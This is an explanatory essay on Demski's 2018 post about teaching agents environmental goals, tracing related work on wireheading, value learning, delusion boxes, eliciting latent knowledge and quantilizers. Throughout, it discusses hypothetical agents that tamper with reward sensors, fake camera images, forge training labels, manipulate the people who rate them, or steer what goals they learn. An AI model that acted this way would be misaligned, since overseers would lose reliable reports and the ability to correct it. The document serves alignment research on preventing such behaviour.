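# Abram Demski's "Stable Pointers to Value II: Environmental Goals"

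## Reward, utility and goals about the world: the ideas of 2011 to 2017

In February 2018 Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Stable Pointers to Value II*, a short essay on how to give an artificial agent a goal about the world. He asks how an agent could come to value, for example, a finished bridge when it learns about bridges only through sensors and human feedback that it may be able to interfere with. The essay compares three ways of teaching such a goal and assumes knowledge of a few papers from the previous seven years.

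In all of those papers, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation. The full record of actions and observations is the *interaction history*. In reinforcement learning, each observation includes a number, the *reward*, and designers build or train the agent to collect as much of it as possible. A *utility function* is a rule for scoring possible futures, which the agent uses to compare its plans. Reward comes to the agent from outside as an input, whereas the utility function is part of how the agent plans.

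*Wireheading* means getting a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score, without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the word to a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is enough to make a moderately intelligent program try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one could get the reward more directly by altering its sensors to always report 1.

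### Dewey's three agents

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, wrote down the reinforcement learner's rule of choice in a form that makes the trouble visible. Let h be the history so far and a an action open to the agent now. Let h′ be a complete history, up to some final step m, that starts with h and then a. The agent has a probability distribution P(h′ | h, a) over how things will go. A reinforcement learner takes the action a that maximizes

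Σ P(h′ | h, a) · (rₖ + … + rₘ)

where the sum runs over all the histories h′, and rₖ to rₘ are the rewards from now until the end. Nothing in this expression refers to chess or bridges or to what the designers had in mind. A reward that comes from tampering counts for as much as any other.

Dewey's *observation-utility agent* puts a utility function in the place of the summed rewards. It maximizes

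Σ P(h′ | h, a) · U(h′)

The designers supply U, and the agent applies it, now, to each future under consideration.

Why would such an agent not rewrite its own U? Suppose one available action overwrites the code for U with a function that returns a million for everything. To rate that action, the agent scores the resulting futures with U as it stands at present. In those futures the agent has a trivial goal and no reason to do anything that the present U rewards, so they score badly. The million never enters the calculation, because the formula has no term for what the utility module will print later on. Hibbard proves a version of this: under some usual assumptions, agents that can modify their utility functions will not choose to. (Later formal work calls this way of planning current-RF optimization, RF being short for reward function.)

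An invented example shows the difference in numbers. An agent is assigned to build a bridge, and a box inspects the work and prints a score. A finished bridge is worth 10, and the agent succeeds in building one with probability 0.9. The agent could instead try to rewrite the box so that it prints 1,000, which works with probability 0.5. A failed attempt at either is worth 0.

| | Build the bridge | Rewrite the box |
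|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 |
| Observation-utility agent | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |

Both agents can hold the same beliefs and predict the 1,000. The observation-utility agent scores futures by the box's present rule, which gives zero to a future without a bridge. It doesn't value the box itself, so it would dismantle the box if that freed up useful steel.

All this assumes that somebody can write U down, and for most goals nobody can. Dewey's *value learner* therefore has a probability distribution over many candidate utility functions, which its experience updates. It maximizes

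Σ P(h′ | h, a) · Σ P(U | h′) · U(h′)

where the inner sum runs over the candidates U. The weights P(U | h′) depend on the whole future history h′, and so on what the agent will have learned by the end. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's paper, explains the reason with a drone delivering a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. The drone starts with equal weight on "go to the home" and "go to the workplace", and can find out the person's location for a small cost. By its present, evenly split weights, one destination is as good as the other and finding out is a waste. Only by the weights it will have afterwards does looking pay.

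Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows what goes wrong otherwise with an example he calls "Cake or Death". An agent gives weight 0.5 to each of two possible utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and it may first ask which function is right. If the agent scores outcomes with its current weights, asking is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it does not ask. If it uses the weights it will have after the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

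### Can a value learner steer what it learns?

An agent that rates its actions by the goals it will end up with may try to end up with easy ones. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey claimed that the agent cannot do this, because no deliberate action can raise the probability of one of the utility functions so long as the distribution over them is well-behaved. Whether the claim holds depends almost entirely on what "well-behaved" means.

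Ordinary probability theory suggests a reading. A doctor who orders a test may become more or less confident that the patient is ill, but before the result is in, her expected later confidence has to equal her present confidence. She cannot order a test *in order to* become surer that the patient is healthy. For a value learner the matching condition is that, for every action a and every candidate U,

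Σ P(h′ | h, a) · P(U | h′) = P(U | h)

The condition holds automatically if the agent's actions cannot change which U is right and the history is only evidence about it. Dewey's formula does not require this. It allows any rule that assigns weights to utility functions given a history, including the rule "the goal is whatever the operator says at noon", and an agent can influence what the operator says.

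Armstrong calls the condition in the equation above "conservation of expected ethics" and works through a case where it fails. The agent is again undecided between cake and death, but it has worked out from earlier observations that the answer would be "cake" if it asked. Asking leads to one cake at full weight, worth 1. Not asking leaves the weights at one half each and leads to three deaths, worth 1.5. So the agent avoids the question because it can foresee the answer, and this time it is using its future weights, as Dewey prescribes.

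He then shows that the equation is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is the easy one before it acts. If it doesn't ask which value is right, it makes three of the easy thing, each weighted at one half, for a total of 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will reply that the right value is the hard one, and it will make one of that, for a total of 1. It therefore does better by not asking. The equation still holds, because cake and death are symmetrical here and the expected weight on each stays at one half whatever the agent does. Armstrong's fix is to require the same equality conditional on any fact, such as "cake is easy". He admits that it isn't clear how to design an agent that satisfies this, and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

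Five years later, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) defined the conditions exactly in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the reward function it learns on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone fixes the probabilities of the reward functions, so that the agent learns its goal only by learning which environment it is in. Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, with a reward of 10 for banking and 1 for medicine.

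If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either of them only reveals a fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, since the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence the outcome, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whatever the career, the child still asks her, because that gives a reward of 9 rather than 1.

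So Dewey's claim holds if the distribution is uninfluenceable, but that is a strong condition. Armstrong and colleagues remark that a learning process that humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward, because much of the appeal of having an agent learn its goal is that humans can correct the goal later.

*Value learners & wireheading* reaches a similar conclusion by a more direct argument. The inner sum in Dewey's third formula, Σ P(U | h′) · U(h′), depends only on h′, so it can be written as V(h′). The value learner then maximizes one fixed function of the history, which makes it an observation-utility agent with a complicated U. It has no incentive to tamper with V. But V itself could still rate manipulating people highly, so Dewey's result helps only someone who already understands and trusts V. The post proposes testing a design by asking whether the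 agent would assign positive expected utility to pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. If it would, the design has a problem, even if the agent's whole job is to flag pictures of the digit 9.

One possible repair is to have the agent predict its own value updates with a model that leaves out the influence of its actions. Demski calls this "a sort of weird doublethink", but Armstrong and colleagues later built a general construction on a related idea. An agent told to "maximize the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" has a reason to write the reward itself. Telling it to "maximize the reward that someone would have written, had we never switched you on" removes that reason, because forging a message tells the agent nothing about what the person would have written.

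The post also argues that Dewey's guarantee applies to the ideal agent and that simple approximations can lose it. No real agent can score complete histories to the end of time. Suppose an agent looks only N steps ahead. At the next step, its successor will also look N steps ahead, and so will care about a time step that the present agent ignores. The present agent counts this as a change in values, so it gains by changing itself to look N − 1 steps ahead next time, then N − 2.

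### A function of histories

In Dewey's proposal, U takes as its input the history, a list of actions and observations that does not directly record whether a bridge exists. The invented example above gave the rewritten box a score of 0 by assuming that U could tell from this list that there was no bridge. If U is a rule about camera images, a future full of convincing images scores as well as a future with a bridge in it. Dewey's design removes the incentive to tamper with the scoring rule but leaves the rule's input open to tampering. His agent pursues goals about the world only so far as U correctly infers the state of the world from the agent's observations.

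In the same year, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* illustrated this with the *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to show itself whatever it likes. As Hibbard reconstructs their argument, let p be the agent's probability that the box exists and r the average reward it can earn without using it, with 1 as the maximum. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p), so using it is better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, that threshold is about 0.71, and the agent can bring p arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring.

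That case concerns reinforcement learners, which one would expect to choose the box. But Ring and Orseau argue that a "goal-seeking" agent would choose it too. This agent scores sequences of observations by a fixed function that gives 1 when the goal is reached, so it is effectively an observation-utility agent under another name.

There is a way out, which Hibbard took. The agent programs the delusion box by an action, and actions are part of the history, so the record of the trick is there for U to use. Hibbard's illustration is his dogs. They are out of sight, he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges them reasonably happy. He is consulting a mental picture that he built up from observations, and a film of happy dogs would not improve it. In his design the agent first infers the most probable model q of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and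 then computes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where z ranges over possible histories of the model's internal states. The result is still a function of h and fits Dewey's formula. The world comes in through the inference.

The drawback is that designers have to define u_q before anyone knows the learned model's internal structure. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions, images or recordings, to match to structures in the model, but he acknowledges that they may match nothing. He supports the approach with two worked examples but no general proof.

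Everitt and Hutter warn that a value learner can distort its own evidence through its sensors. For example, a chess agent might give probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. If it loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1, only the second function fits what it observes, so it becomes certain of that function and counts the loss as a success. To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent only those actions for which the probability it predicts for each reward matches the probability implied by its beliefs about utility functions. They prove that this removes the incentive to distort the evidence for an agent that acts once and receives one reward.

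They also warn that defining a utility function on states of the world does not by itself prevent self-delusion, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. A function that rates each state by the reward the sensors report in it is a valid function of the state. It gives high utility to states in which the agent has deluded itself, and no reward the agent observes can be evidence against the function.

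### The sandwich problem

In 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed "generalizable environmental goals" among eight open research topics. This was their name for the question of how to make a system robustly pursue a goal about the state of its environment rather than about its sensory data. They credit Dewey and Hibbard with a good general framework, but point out that it doesn't specify what kind of thing a world state is, what prior to put on utility functions, or how observations bear on which utility function is right. They describe Dewey's agent as learning a utility function over world states, but in his formulas the utility function takes the history as its argument. This may be why it is so easy to overlook that the framework leaves world states undefined.

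Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that should put food in a room. The trainers set objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings, or a person in the room presses a button whenever there is food. The training data fit three different outcomes. In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room. In state B, it has placed a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button. In state C, it has unplugged the camera and scale and connected itself to a delusion box. Better sensors make B harder to achieve, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this would work against a highly capable system. They would like the system to rate B as a failure even when it could achieve it.

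Their tentative proposal starts from a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich, because a person put it there while the system observed. The system learns a function φ that compresses its very detailed description of a state into a short list of features, and the utility of a state s is its closeness to G in those features:

U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖

The system selects φ so that the features predict future observations well. A and the fake, B, look alike now, but if the camera moves, B turns out to be a sheet of paper, so features that predict well have to tell them apart.

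It does not deal with the delusion box. A good enough box would respond to every later action with exactly the observations that would have followed from A. Choosing features for prediction then gives no reason to separate C from A, and U rates them alike. Taylor and colleagues suggest also looking backwards in time. Just before the system is fully inside the box, it could still back out and find no sandwich on the table, so that earlier state must lie far from A. If φ is only allowed to change slowly, C must lie near that earlier state, and therefore far from A too.

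They call this worth exploring and say that it needs formalizing. One gap is that limiting the size of each step does not limit the sum of many steps. If a system slid into its delusion gradually, or stayed there long enough, its features might drift back to those of a room with a sandwich.

### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

Demski connected these ideas in a 2017 post, *Stable Pointers to Value*. Philosophers distinguish mentioning a word, as in "'Paris' has five letters", from using it, as in "Paris has a river". Demski applies this distinction to Dewey's first two agents. A reinforcement learner maximizes "the function in the utility module", whatever that function is, so it can succeed by replacing the function. An observation-utility agent maximizes the specific function that the module actually contains.

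This switch solves what he calls the *easy problem of wireheading*, which is tampering with a utility function that one can write down. The *hard problem* arises when the standard is a human judgment that nobody can write down. Suppose the designers tell an observation-utility agent to maximize how satisfied a person is. The agent must predict the person's verdict, and it can improve that verdict by manipulating the person, who now plays the role of the box in the bridge example. Adding uncertainty about U, as Dewey does, doesn't obviously help, because someone must still define how the person's behaviour counts as evidence. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski writes that any such definition is usually manipulable, "often to the point of wireheading". Approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would rate highest and do not plan for later approval, are one attempt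 to avoid this problem.

The 2017 post also describes a case where the easy problem turns into the hard one. The utility function in this case is "whatever humanity would decide on after deliberating under ideal conditions". The definition may be exact, but nobody can compute the answer, so the agent has to estimate it. The imagined deliberators simulate the real world to understand it better, and their simulation contains an exact copy of the agent that can take control of their decision. Since the copy makes the same decisions as the agent, the agent can decide to push the deliberation towards something easy to satisfy, and so make its own utility function easy to satisfy without changing its code.

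## The 2018 post: three ways to teach an agent a goal about the world

*Stable Pointers to Value II* opens by sorting earlier designs into reinforcement learners, observation-utility agents and approval-directed agents. Demski's observation-utility agents include those of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which try to maximize a person's reward without initially knowing what it is. Approval-directed agents are meant to avoid the hard problem of wireheading, which observation-utility agents still face.

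### Approval-directed agents

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the design in *Approval directed agents*, on the explanatory website Arbital. An agent called Arthur has an overseer called Hugh. At each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to actually rate anything, so Arthur can estimate the ratings Hugh would give if he had hours for each decision, as well as assistants and powerful computers.

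Suppose the bridge-building agent could convince its overseer that an unfinished bridge is finished. An agent that plans for later approval has a reason to do this, since the overseer will then be pleased. An approval-directed agent considers only how the overseer would rate the deception itself, and he would rate it badly. Demski compares this with Dewey's design, because Christiano puts the human inside the agent's planning, where Dewey put the utility function.

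Demski names two difficulties. The first is whether anyone can trust the agent's learned model of the human's evaluations. The agent acts on predicted ratings, and a search for the highest prediction will tend to pick actions that the model overrates. The second is that even accurate predictions can mislead if the ratings have the wrong form. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a road bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Hugh's ratings have to reflect how bad a collapse would be. If he rated a crossing that ends in collapse at −1,000, for instance, the expected rating of crossing would fall to about −9.

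The other difficulty is how such an agent could compete with one that plans ahead. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves that its overseer thinks are good, and a planner plays the moves that win. Christiano accepts that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by his own ability or Hugh's, whichever is less, but he is cautiously optimistic, partly because Arthur could help Hugh to become a better overseer. He thinks it more important to find out whether an intelligent agent can predict approval without pursuing goals of its own internally. (Steven Byrnes published a new defence of approval direction in 2026.)

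### Learning from observations

The rest of the post looks for a similar progression among ways of teaching an environmental goal, the problem Taylor and colleagues posed in 2016. Demski calls the analogy "fairly messy". The simplest method is supervised learning. Trainers show a neural network recordings of successful bridge-building and of other things, and it learns to tell them apart. The network's output then guides the agent.

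In the invented example from the previous section, a finished bridge was worth 10 and the agent's chance of building one was 0.9. Now suppose the score depends on what the camera shows, and the agent has a third option: playing a video of a finished bridge in front of the camera. This scores 10 for certain.

| | Build the bridge | Rewrite the scoring rule | Play the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | 9 | 500 | 10 |
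| Observation-utility agent that scores camera images | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Observation-utility agent that scores its world model | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Dewey's design is no help against the video, because the present scoring rule already approves of it.

The trainers can put a television in front of the camera themselves and label the result "no bridge". The network may learn to recognize televisions, but the agent can still try a painted backdrop, a scale model or an edited image file. The agent searches all its options for one that the network accepts, so the trainers have to train the network to reject every such trick in advance. Demski adds that the agent may keep learning after the network's training ends and find tricks that nobody knew of during training. He likens the method to punishing a reinforcement learner each time it touches its reward circuit.

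Arbital's *Environmental goals*, which includes comments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes a way to test whether an agent could learn from enough such examples not to fool itself at all. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on a plate. During training, the agent has a narrow range of actions, only some of the variables can change, and the reward always equals E₁. Later, the agent's range of actions widens, and it can change other variables that produce reward more easily and without an apricot. In a solution, the agent has to use the wider range to put more apricots on plates, so freezing its learning doesn't count. The designers also can't rely on a sensor that the agent can never reach.

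One approach is to widen the range several times while an extra signal marks which rewards were fake, then turn the signal off and see what the agent does with new opportunities. Yudkowsky thinks this is worth trying but ad hoc, because the agent may learn only to avoid one kind of interference that it causes itself. If somebody else began to meddle with the reward button, Yudkowsky would have more hope for an agent that had identified the apricot as the cause of its sense data.

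### Learning from a world model

In Demski's second method, *model-utility learning*, the system first learns a model of the world by trying only to predict well. Separately, it learns a classifier whose input is the state of this model. The trainers still supply labelled recordings. The system infers what was physically happening in each one, and the classifier learns which of those situations count as building a bridge.

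If the agent now considers playing the video, its model predicts a riverbank with a screen, a camera and no bridge, so the plan scores 0. A trick that never came up in training should also fail, because it doesn't involve building a bridge.

The method also copes with an *ontological crisis*, which happens when an agent adopts a better model of the world that does not contain the things its goal refers to. For example, an agent that once thought in terms of beams and cables might come to think in terms of atoms. It can then redescribe the original recordings in the new terms and learn the classifier again from the same labels.

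The method uses the same two steps as Hibbard's design, but Demski's classifier learns from examples once the model exists, so nobody has to define the utility function in advance. Hibbard mentions his 2008 work as a precedent for the relearning. It proposed that future machines should constantly relearn to recognize humans and their emotions.

In a later comment under the 2017 post, Demski used this method to divide the delusion box into two problems, as he had done with wireheading. In the easy problem, the agent's model represents the box correctly. An agent with a model-based utility function then has no reason to enter the box, and gains nothing if it enters by accident and knows that it has. The hard problem is that no agent has a perfect model of the world, so some things may act as delusion boxes without the agent's model showing that they do.

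### What else fits the labels

Demski's main objection to model-utility learning is that the classifier may learn the wrong concept. A good world model will include the physical event of people labelling the recordings, so the classifier may settle on "a situation that people recorded for this system and labelled as a bridge" instead of "bridge". This unintended concept fits the training data at least as well.

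One reader asked whether this was ordinary overfitting, as when a system that learns the piano in a green room concludes that piano-playing requires green walls. Trainers can correct that mistake by recording someone playing in a red room, but new examples can't correct the labelling hypothesis, because the trainers record and label every example they add. To separate the two concepts, they would need a bridge that they had not labelled as a bridge, and they cannot use one as a positive example without labelling it. An agent that adopted the labelling hypothesis would aim to get situations into its training records with the right label, for instance by forging the records or manipulating the people who write them.

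Mistakes in the labels make matters worse, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people label 100 recordings and get 2 of them wrong. A learner that believes in "bridge" and expects a 2% error rate gives these labels a probability of 0.98⁹⁸ × 0.02², or about 1 in 18,000. The labelling hypothesis gives them a probability of 1, provided that the world model includes the files where the labels are stored. In bits, its advantage is

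−98 log₂ 0.98 − 2 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 2.9 + 11.3 ≈ 14

With 1,000 labels and 20 errors, it is about 141 bits.

A prior that favours simple concepts could outweigh this. If each extra bit of description halves a concept's prior probability, "bridge" stays more probable after the 100 labels if the labelling hypothesis takes at least 15 more bits to describe. This is plausible, since that hypothesis has to specify certain people, their files and this particular system. But the difference in length is fixed, while at a constant error rate each further label adds about 0.14 bits of evidence for the labelling hypothesis. Even a 100-bit advantage would be gone after roughly 700 labels. To be safe for any amount of data, the prior would have to rule out concepts that refer to the system's own training, or penalize them more heavily as the labels accumulate. Simplicity alone is enough only if the labels contain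 no errors and the learner expects none, because then the two concepts fit equally well.

### Asking people about hypotheses

The third method, *human hypothesis evaluation*, keeps the world model but has people give feedback that helps judge the system's hypotheses about the goal. The system tries to anticipate their judgments when it chooses between hypotheses. Demski writes that he is not sure exactly how this should work. One version is to ask people to classify made-up examples, including ones from imaginary worlds where nobody evaluates bridges. For example, the labelling hypothesis implies that a sound bridge on a planet without people isn't a bridge, because nobody there recorded or labelled it, but a person will say that it is.

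This works only if people understand what they are judging, so the system must explain its learned models in human terms. Demski calls that problem "its own pandora's box".

Invented worlds also do not rule out a close relative of the labelling hypothesis, "whatever people would call a bridge when they read the description". This version agrees with people's answers about every world, real or imaginary, and differs from "bridge" only where a description misleads them. Demski explicitly sets it aside when he states his objection. People could reject it if they could inspect the hypothesis itself, but they would need the explanations to do that.

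In the comments, one reader was frustrated that an AI with a good model of the world could not simply be shown some things in it and told to do things like that. A reply agreed that there should intuitively be a way to tell the system what mistake it is making without changing how it gets feedback, but concluded that "you have to change the feedback loop". It suggested learning what a human would want the agent to do in each situation, instead of learning a utility function. This is close to approval direction and has the same problem, because people would have to understand the agent's possible states of mind to say what it should do in each one.

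### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) takes its name from Demski's posts and starts with what humans value. People value things like trees and other people's happiness, which are *latent variables* that they infer from sense data using a model of the world. Some of these variables may not correspond to anything. For example, someone may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, and it is unclear what an AI should do for them when there are no ghosts. Wentworth's problem is to say which things in the world, or in an AI's model of it, correspond to the variables in a human's model, and what "correspond" means.

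Demski's third method relies on people judging descriptions, so it needs an answer to a problem Wentworth raises. He imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when they notice mass graves in a news broadcast, and the AI concludes that they want killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead, as in approval direction, also has problems. People cannot foresee all the effects of an action, and their model of the world may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into their model at all, just as genetic engineering would have meant nothing to a premodern thinker.

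In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) separates this mismatch from related problems, including the manipulation of humans and the fact that behaviour alone does not determine what a person values. He gives the example of people who think of depression as one thing, and an AI whose better model contains only a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. The AI should not aim to convince people that depression has been cured. Demski suggests that it use models that, *according to human beliefs*, track what people care about. People need not hold the AI to their own estimates, because a patient can believe that a brilliant psychiatrist judges depression better than the patient does.

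He also returns to the 2018 objection. A system can conclude that reward comes from achieving the task or from the reward process. The first conclusion will usually predict reward slightly less accurately, so the system needs some other reason to favor it. He proposes either a strong prior or feedback on how the system thinks as well as on what it does. The illustration above suggests how strong the prior would have to be.

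### Eliciting latent knowledge

The best-known version of the objection comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the forecasts that look good. Some of those sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not forecast the images so well. So the designers train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state, using only cases where people are confident of the answer.

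Two reporters do well in training. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. They agree on the training cases unless the people make a mistake, in which case training favours the simulator because it copies the mistake. The human simulator resembles the labelling hypothesis that the invented worlds failed to rule out.

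ARC invited proposals for telling the two apart. One idea in ARC's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator bases its answers on the video alone. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent *robustly capable* if it acts optimally however the environment shifts, and *honest* if it reports what it believes most likely. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training can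 still produce a simulator, provided the training method does not favor some robustly capable agents over others. They assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the results do not depend on Wentworth's mismatch.

Demski's labelling hypothesis can read every error from the record, even random ones, whereas a simulator gains only from errors that it can predict. Friedl and colleagues note that training may still favour honesty if the errors are just noise. They offer no solution, but their theorem does not rule out methods that favour one capable agent over another, for example because they look inside the model or because honest concepts come more naturally to the model.

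Several proposals from 2026 try to use this room. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a language model to take on a separate, honest persona that reports on the model's behavior. On an Anthropic benchmark, the persona detected 96% of invented forms of cheating that a model had learned and that an outside observer could not have recognized. According to the paper, some of this may come from shortcuts in the training data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) shows a model evaluations of varying quality during training and then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator appears in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate, and it could answer as if for an unusually careful human instead, because that would also fit the data.

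Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether truth is the concept most naturally found by methods that draw answers from a language model using no labels, or labels only for easy tasks. One dataset consisted of political statements, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. Most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. On school mathematics problems, results got worse when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Combining several methods helped only in part. The models, Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, were well behind the best of 2026, and a stronger model might represent truth more prominently. But in these tests a preference for the most salient concept often picked out something other than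 truth, so a prior that favours salient concepts cannot be relied on to choose "bridge" over "what people label as a bridge".

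## Recursive quantilization, 2018 to 2020

Each of the three teaching methods in Demski's essay fixes one fault in the feedback but runs into another. His third post in the series, published later in 2018, starts from this pattern. If every fix moves the problem up a level, perhaps a system could take feedback at all levels at once.

The idea grew out of a conversation with Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, about "going meta". Chan's example was learning human values from behaviour, which alone does not determine them. People could label examples of people trying to do things with the values each example expresses, and a system could learn from the labels how to infer values. If that went wrong too, people could teach the system how to learn from labels. Chan was mostly suspicious of this strategy. Demski wanted to know what would happen if it were repeated without end, although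 he wrote that the idea seemed fairly hopeless.

Demski thinks search causes the trouble at each level. Any utility function that people can write down rates some bad plans highly, and a thorough search will find them. People can give feedback on how to search, but then the system has to search for the best interpretation of that feedback. His proposal limits how hard the system searches at every level, using a method from Jessica Taylor, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

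### Quantilizers

Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a distribution over options that people have reason to trust, such as the plans human engineers might propose, weighted by how likely they are to propose each one. It ranks the options by utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, with the same relative weights as before. It imitates the engineers when q = 1 and acts more like a maximizer as q approaches 0.

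Suppose that a random option from the trusted distribution is catastrophic with probability c. For the quantilizer, the probability is

P(catastrophe | top q) = P(catastrophe and top q) / q ≤ c / q

because the catastrophic options in the top fraction cannot be more probable than all the catastrophic options together. If c is one in a million and q is 1%, the risk is at most one in ten thousand. Costs in general behave the same way. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) puts Taylor's result, relying on the top 1% costs on average at most 100 times as much as relying on the trusted distribution.

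In the bridge example, an agent that scored camera images preferred playing a video (10 points) to building the bridge (9 points on average). If only one in a million engineers' plans involves faking the images, a quantilizer with q at 1% picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. The quantilizer still gives the fake the top score, but its choice depends less on the score.

Taylor and colleagues justify the method by showing that no other strategy does better in the worst case when the designers know only that the harm the utility function leaves out is low on average under the trusted distribution. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, since staying close to a trusted policy is now common practice. For example, training chatbots on human ratings usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The commenter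 also mentions a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to draw N options and take the best. With 100 draws, the chance that any of them is catastrophic is similarly bounded, at most 100c, again one in ten thousand.

Taylor and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding a distribution from which a random draw is safe and a draw from the top 1% is likely to do the job. If only one plan in a thousand would produce a sound bridge, about nine in ten of the plans in the top 1% will fail. The designers can lower q, but Demski and Scott Garrabrant warn in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that this seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. They add that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI is more hopeful in its summary, which says that building a maximizer may be so unusual under the trusted distribution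 that a quantilizer would seldom do it. In a comment in Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI says that how to train a quantilizer is also an open problem.

Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly when they have to choose repeatedly. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, each with a probability of 1% under the trusted distribution. The sequence has a probability of one in a million, but an agent that quantilizes each choice separately, with q at 1%, might make all three every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but has to assume a form of independence between costs.

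### Quantilizing the search for a safe distribution

Demski's third post deals with the case where the designers believe the utility function is accurate enough on some distribution but don't know which one.

1. The system has to learn the safe distribution from human feedback.
2. To do this it searches for a distribution that fits the feedback, and a thorough search may find one that only looks safe to people.
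3. The system therefore quantilizes this search, which takes a trusted distribution over distributions.
4. Nobody knows that one either, so the system has to learn it by another search, which it also quantilizes, and so on.

At first the system has very broad beliefs about what might be safe. It hardly optimizes, and asks people questions by default. As it learns, it can favor the questions that resolve the most important ambiguities. To keep the number of levels manageable, it learns one safe distribution for all of them, which should capture something like the human sense of a way of doing things that isn't "fishy".

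| Level | What the system looks for |
|---|---|
| Object level | Plans that achieve high utility |
| Meta 1 | Distributions containing only plans that the utility function evaluates correctly |
| Meta 2 | Distributions containing only those distributions over plans that the learning method at meta 1 can evaluate correctly |

Demski mainly worries that people will struggle to give useful feedback at even slightly high meta levels. An engineer can judge a plan for a bridge by reading it, but to judge a distribution over plans, she has to look at typical and atypical members, make sure her sample is representative, and check that the code isn't pursuing a goal of its own.

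A sample alone won't reveal rare disasters. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million is catastrophic, she would have to check about three million random plans and find no catastrophic ones. At meta 2, every item in her sample is a distribution that needs such a check. Demski concluded that people would need far better tools for understanding what goes on inside a system. His earlier method of having people judge the system's hypotheses already depended on such tools, and the recursion requires them to be more capable.

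### Learning without a gold standard

Demski gave the idea a formal model in *Learning Normativity* (2020). By "normativity" he means how one should behave, and his main example is language. People make mistakes when they speak, know only some of the rules of grammar, and sometimes misjudge whether a sentence is correct. Children still learn the language from this evidence, though none of it is fully reliable, and some come to use it better than their teachers.

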